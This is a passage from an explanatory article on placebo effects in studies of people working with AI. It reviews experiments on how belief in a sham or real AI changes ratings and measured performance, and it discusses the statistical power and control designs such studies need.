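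Differences between the questions may also partly explain why participants had high expectations but gave flat ratings later. Participants stated their expectations of a configuration by comparing it with the others, but they later rated only the round they had just finished. In interviews, many described the simpler sham AI as smoother or faster, so they may have felt an improvement that the questionnaires did not capture, though some of them wondered whether they had just had more practice.

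In *The Illusion of Performance*, a study that did not involve AI, Bosch, Welsch and colleagues (2024) told 18 people that a computer screen was refreshing its image 60 or 240 times a second. This was true in only half of the rounds. The rating questions asked for a comparison, and participants rated their performance higher when they thought they had the faster screen, whichever one they actually had. They did so both before and after clicking on targets.

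Reaction times did not differ significantly between the labels, but this is weak evidence about the effect of belief. The real refresh rates made no significant difference either, so the experiment may have been too insensitive to detect even a real improvement. Because every round had either a fast or a slow label, Bosch and colleagues can't tell whether the fast label raised ratings or the slow one lowered them.

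An AI label can also make people like something less. Von Felten and colleagues cite Sridharan and colleagues' (2025) experiment on game dialogue, in which people rated a story more favourably when they believed a human had written it. The participants were rating a product rather than help with a task. Von Felten and colleagues also suggest that placebo effects of AI may depend heavily on context, citing *Let's Be Realistic* (Gonnermann-Müller, Sahling and Haase, 2025), a paper on the use of an AI recommender in a complex management setting.

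### Why small samples can't settle the question

The results for measured performance conflict less than they seem to, because most of these experiments were too small to detect an effect like the one Kloft and colleagues report. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the effect is real. With one difference score per person and the usual threshold of .05, the number of people needed is approximately

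n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / dz² ≈ 7.85 / dz²

This formula gives about 545 people for a dz of 0.12. The 75 people in Kosch and colleagues' second experiment were enough to detect a dz of about 0.32. For the 28 people in the mouse experiment, the formula gives a detectable dz of about 0.53, and an exact calculation for this small sample gives 0.55. By the same standard, the letter experiment, with 58 people, had only about a 15% chance of detecting a dz of 0.12.

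These numbers depend partly on the task. More trials per person make each difference score less noisy, which raises dz and lowers the number of people needed. This helps only up to a point, because the effect itself may vary between people. A dz from 400 letter trials is therefore only a rough guide to the dz to expect from 80 word puzzles.

The mouse experiment can still rule out a large benefit. Its reported averages and test result imply a margin of error of roughly 0.14 bits per second, or 2 to 3%, for the difference between two conditions. The sham AI in the letter experiment sped people up by about 1%, and an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected in the mouse experiment. Believing that an AI is helping may therefore improve performance by about 1%, or not at all.

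The mixed performance judgments are harder to explain by low power. The experiments also asked different questions, and people seem more likely to report an improvement when asked to compare conditions.

| Study | People analysed | Performance expectation | Performance judgment | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, Experiment I | 255 | Higher with the error-based description only | Higher with the error-based description only | No significant difference |
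| Kosch and colleagues, Experiment II | 75 | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Villa and colleagues | 27 | Higher | Not clearly above neutral | Not measured; no clear average change in risk-taking |
| Kloft and colleagues | 64 (58 for performance) | Higher, with no clear difference between descriptions | Mixed | Slightly faster and more accurate, but uncertain |
| Von Felten and colleagues | 28 | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
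| Bosch and colleagues (no AI) | 18 | Higher with the "fast" screen | Higher with the "fast" screen | No significant difference |

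## What the effect means for tests of people working with real AI

Researchers testing a working AI have reason to account for participants' belief in it, because many of these tests rely on participants' ratings. Belief affects ratings more readily than response speed, and believing in a sham AI makes people respond only about 1% faster at most.

### Separating the AI's help from belief

The usual test compares people working alone with people who use an AI and know it. The groups differ in two ways, because only one has the AI and only one believes it is getting help. A two-by-two design varies these separately. Here are some invented average scores on a 100-point test:

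| | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about an AI | 60 | 67 |
| Told that an AI is helping | 62 | 70 |

The usual test compares 70 with 60 and reports a gain of 10 points. Comparing the working AI with a sham one gives 8 points (70 − 62), while comparing a hidden AI with nothing gives 7 (67 − 60). Belief alone adds 2 (62 − 60). The AI adds more when people know about it, perhaps because they pay more attention to its suggestions, and the size of this interaction is

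(70 − 62) − (67 − 60) = 1

The 10 points therefore consist of 7 from the AI, 2 from belief and 1 from having both together.

In a study of a real AI, the control group often knows that other people are getting the AI. Suppose the AI group averages 70 points. If this knowledge discourages the control group and lowers its average from 60 to 58, the measured benefit of the AI rises from 10 points to 12, although the AI is no better.

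Filling in the whole table requires many participants. If each person gets one condition and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about the same as in Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, 80% power requires about 63 people per group to detect the 10-point difference in the usual comparison and about 98 to detect the 8-point difference in the comparison with a sham. Detecting the 2-point effect of belief requires about 1,570 per group, and detecting the 1-point interaction requires about 12,600 in each of four groups. Most researchers who want to know whether an AI works would do better to compare it with a good sham than to measure the effect of belief separately.

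Kosch and colleagues found 27 relevant papers in their literature search, and only four had a placebo control. The other 23 either compared a sham with a baseline or mentioned placebo effects as a possible problem. Because the search looked for the word "placebo", it can't show what share of all user studies have such a control. It may also have missed studies that used a sham without calling it a placebo.

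### Sham AI and hidden AI

A sham works best when the real system acts in the background. People can't easily tell whether software is choosing their puzzles or smoothing their cursor movements, but they will notice at once if a chat assistant does nothing. Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that a placebo control may be impossible when participants can easily identify the sham, and can also be inefficient or unethical.

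Researchers could use a weaker chatbot as the sham, but they would then be measuring one chatbot's advantage over another. A sham can also lower people's scores by wasting their time with useless answers. If their average falls from 62 to 59, the working AI will seem to add 11 points instead of 8, and the sham will exaggerate the benefit by more than the usual test does.

Hiding a working AI avoids that problem. Kloft and colleagues recommend not telling participants about the AI where possible. This could work for spelling correction or the ranking of search results, and participants could agree in advance that the researchers will explain some features only afterwards. It could not work for a chatbot. Roganović (2024), in *Familiarity with ChatGPT Features Modifies Expectations and Learning Outcomes of Dental Students*, makes the broader claim that participants in tests of AI cannot be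 blinded (kept unaware of whether they are using it), but this is not true of every system.

Hiding the AI from participants can also make a system seem less useful than it is. Someone who doesn't know that a program flagged part of a scan may ignore the mark instead of looking again or asking why it's there.

In Roganović's own experiment with 104 dental students, those who read a description of ChatGPT but did not use it averaged 4.65 out of 7 on a pharmacology quiz, against 3.61 for those who neither read about it nor used it. A placebo effect is an unlikely explanation, because reading the description did not raise students' expectations that ChatGPT would improve their work. The students chose their own groups, so the more motivated ones may have chosen to read the description. Its readers may also have benefited from the example pharmacology questions Roganović had added, which followed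 the same pattern as the quiz.

### The same system under different descriptions

Researchers can also give everyone the same working system and change only what they tell people about it. This suits studies of chatbots because no participant has to use one that doesn't work. In the invented example, this means comparing 70 with 67, which shows the effect of belief when the AI is on but not the effect of the AI itself.

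In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes (MIT News, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). They randomly assigned people to read beforehand that the chatbot cared about them, had no motives or would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

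People who read that the chatbot was caring rated its mental health advice more highly. In that group, 88% believed the description, compared with only 44% of those who read that the chatbot was manipulative. Kloft and colleagues similarly struggled to make people expect an AI to harm their performance.

The description also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect better conversations, which would not strictly be a placebo effect because the AI was behaving differently. When a system responds to its user, the user's beliefs can change the help it gives as well as how the user sees that help. The effects were larger with the GPT-3 chatbot than with ELIZA, so tests with a simple chatbot may poorly predict how people respond to a modern one.

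The paper's abstract compares people by the motive they perceived rather than the description they were given. That comparison is weaker, because someone who enjoys a conversation may both conclude that the chatbot cares and rate it highly.

Klesel and Messer offered people two chatbots that secretly used the same model, GPT-4o mini. One had five stars for performance and a poor energy rating, and the other had three stars and a good energy rating. Of 173 people who saw both ratings, 68 chose the efficient chatbot. They were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star one (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated their chatbot's quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but people who choose an efficient model may differ in other ways from people who choose a powerful one. Assigning people to the labels at random would have ruled out this explanation.

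The method is more useful for comparing two AI systems. Researchers can give both the same neutral name and description, so that participants start with similar expectations of each. This doesn't require a sham system and is often easy with chatbots, although people may recognise a familiar one by its style.

### Active controls and measured expectations

An active control group does something else instead of nothing. In a test of a chatbot, for example, the control group might use a search engine. But this controls for belief only if people expect as much from the search engine as from the chatbot.

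Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) made this argument in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* about research on whether action video games improve attention and perception. Control groups in that research often played *Tetris* or *The Sims* for the same amount of time. According to the University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, the researchers ran two surveys of 200 people, who watched a clip of one of the games and then saw the tests. People expected the action game to help more than the control game on exactly the tests where earlier experiments had found that it did.

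This match means that expectations could explain the benefits of action games, but people might simply have guessed correctly which skills the games train. *No Evidence of Expectancy Effect on Visuospatial Attention in Cognitive Training* (Gonçalves, 2024) reported no sign that expectations affected attention in this kind of training.

Boot and colleagues suggest measuring expectations in a separate group of people before the experiment, to avoid influencing the actual participants. If people expect more from the chatbot than from the search engine, researchers can change the descriptions until the expectations match. Researchers could also make the control group expect more improvement than the treatment group. If the treatment group still does better, higher expectations can't be the reason. These expectations may be hard to create with AI, since even people who had to understand Kloft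 and colleagues' negative description did not expect to do worse with the AI.

Kosch and colleagues suggest that when a sham isn't practical, researchers should measure participants' expectations and adjust for them statistically. But this adjustment can mislead, because the condition itself changes expectations. Suppose hearing about the AI raises expectations by one point on a seven-point scale, and within each group, people who expect one point more score five points higher, mostly because they are better at the task. Adjusting for expectations would then cut the 10-point gain to 5, although belief contributed at most 3 points.

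Researchers could avoid this by measuring attitudes to AI in general before anyone learns their condition, but random assignment already balances those attitudes between groups on average. Adjusting for them also can't remove a difference in expectations that the system description creates later. Measured expectations are therefore more useful for detecting a difference between the groups than for correcting the result.

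Kloft and colleagues also recommend including a sham condition, interviewing people about their expectations and tracking how information about the system affects their judgments and behaviour. They advise researchers who have to mention the AI to explain its limitations and stage of development. Their own results suggest that such a warning may not be enough, although a comprehension check might help.

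Researchers have not agreed on standard controls. Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive AI*, proposed a workshop on the problem at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. A 2023 draft, *Workshop on Developing HCI Study Designs Resistant to the Bias of User Expectations*, planned talks on placebos in medicine and on sham systems, and invited researchers to present their own designs for feedback. It aimed to develop standards but did not set any. The draft also incorrectly states that Kosch and colleagues found better performance and lower workload.

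### Misjudging one's work with a real AI

Even without a placebo effect, people can misjudge how well they did with a working AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. In their second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own score.

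| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Alone | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People who used AI and people who didn't both overestimated their scores by about four questions on average. These averages don't support the headline of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In the first study, a statistical model did estimate more overconfidence with ChatGPT, but the people without AI came from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

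In the second study, the two groups' estimates differed by 3.5 questions and their scores by 3.6, so the estimates reflected the benefit of ChatGPT almost exactly. In the first study, people who had used ChatGPT compared their result with what they thought they would have managed alone. They put the difference at 4.9 questions, but their actual advantage over the people in the earlier experiment was about 3.5. As in the experiments with sham AI, asking people to compare conditions may make the AI seem more helpful than asking each group about its own work.

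A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. In a 2026 update, METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but it considered the new estimate unreliable because some developers did not want to work without AI and avoided submitting certain tasks.

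Neither Fernandes and colleagues nor METR included a sham AI, so their results show errors in self-assessment, not placebo effects. The developers may have felt faster because they believed in AI, or because typing less made the work easier. Whatever the reason, researchers should not treat people's own estimates as a measure of how much an AI helps.

Combining many studies doesn't separate the effect of belief from the effect of the AI's help either. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, examined how well people and AI perform together. Fernandes and colleagues explain that it distinguishes augmentation, where people with AI outperform people alone, from synergy, where they outperform both people alone and AI alone. Neither comparison involves a sham or a hidden AI, so a belief effect common to the original experiments would remain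 in the combined result.

### Are existing studies biased towards AI?

In HIIT's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* (2024), a news item about the letter experiment, Welsch suggests that in much of the field's research, expectations may have made AI systems look better than they are.

The placebo effect is a reasonable worry for questionnaires, because descriptions alone have changed ratings of immersion, performance and chatbot quality in several experiments, though not in all. A study that reports only that people preferred the new AI, or felt more productive with it, is therefore weak evidence of how well it works. The bias could also lower ratings if the system falls short of people's high hopes, or if its label suggests that it is a weaker version.

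The claim is much weaker for measured performance. People with ChatGPT answered 18 percentage points more of the logic questions correctly than people without it. In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, the top of the 95% range for the effect of belief was only about 6 points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but there is a more direct reason to credit ChatGPT. Working alone, it averaged 13.65 out of 20, slightly more than the people using it, and many participants in the first study said they had relied heavily on its answers, which belief alone could not have given them.

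A difference in expectations could still account for all of a small gain, such as a new version of a system making people 1% faster. Villa and colleagues also point out in the workshop draft that most placebo experiments are tightly controlled and involve little contact with the researchers. An ordinary user study, where an enthusiastic inventor demonstrates a new system in person, might produce a larger effect. This is plausible, but the experiments described here did not test it.

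### When belief should count

It sometimes makes sense to leave the effect of belief in the results, because people who use an AI at work usually know they are using it. If the scores in the invented example came from doctors reading scans, a hospital deciding whether to buy the system might reasonably care about the full 10 points, since its doctors would have both the AI and the belief.

That figure is useful only if belief has the same effect in daily work as in the study. A study may last an hour, but the hospital will use the system for years, and doctors' enthusiasm may fade as they see its mistakes. The hospital should also look at measured performance, since doctors who merely feel more accurate won't make better diagnoses.

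The total effect is a poor guide for choosing between systems. Suppose doctors score 70 on average with a famous product and 69 with an unknown one, but the famous name alone adds two points. The unknown product is then better by one point, and a hospital could discover this by testing both under the same neutral name.
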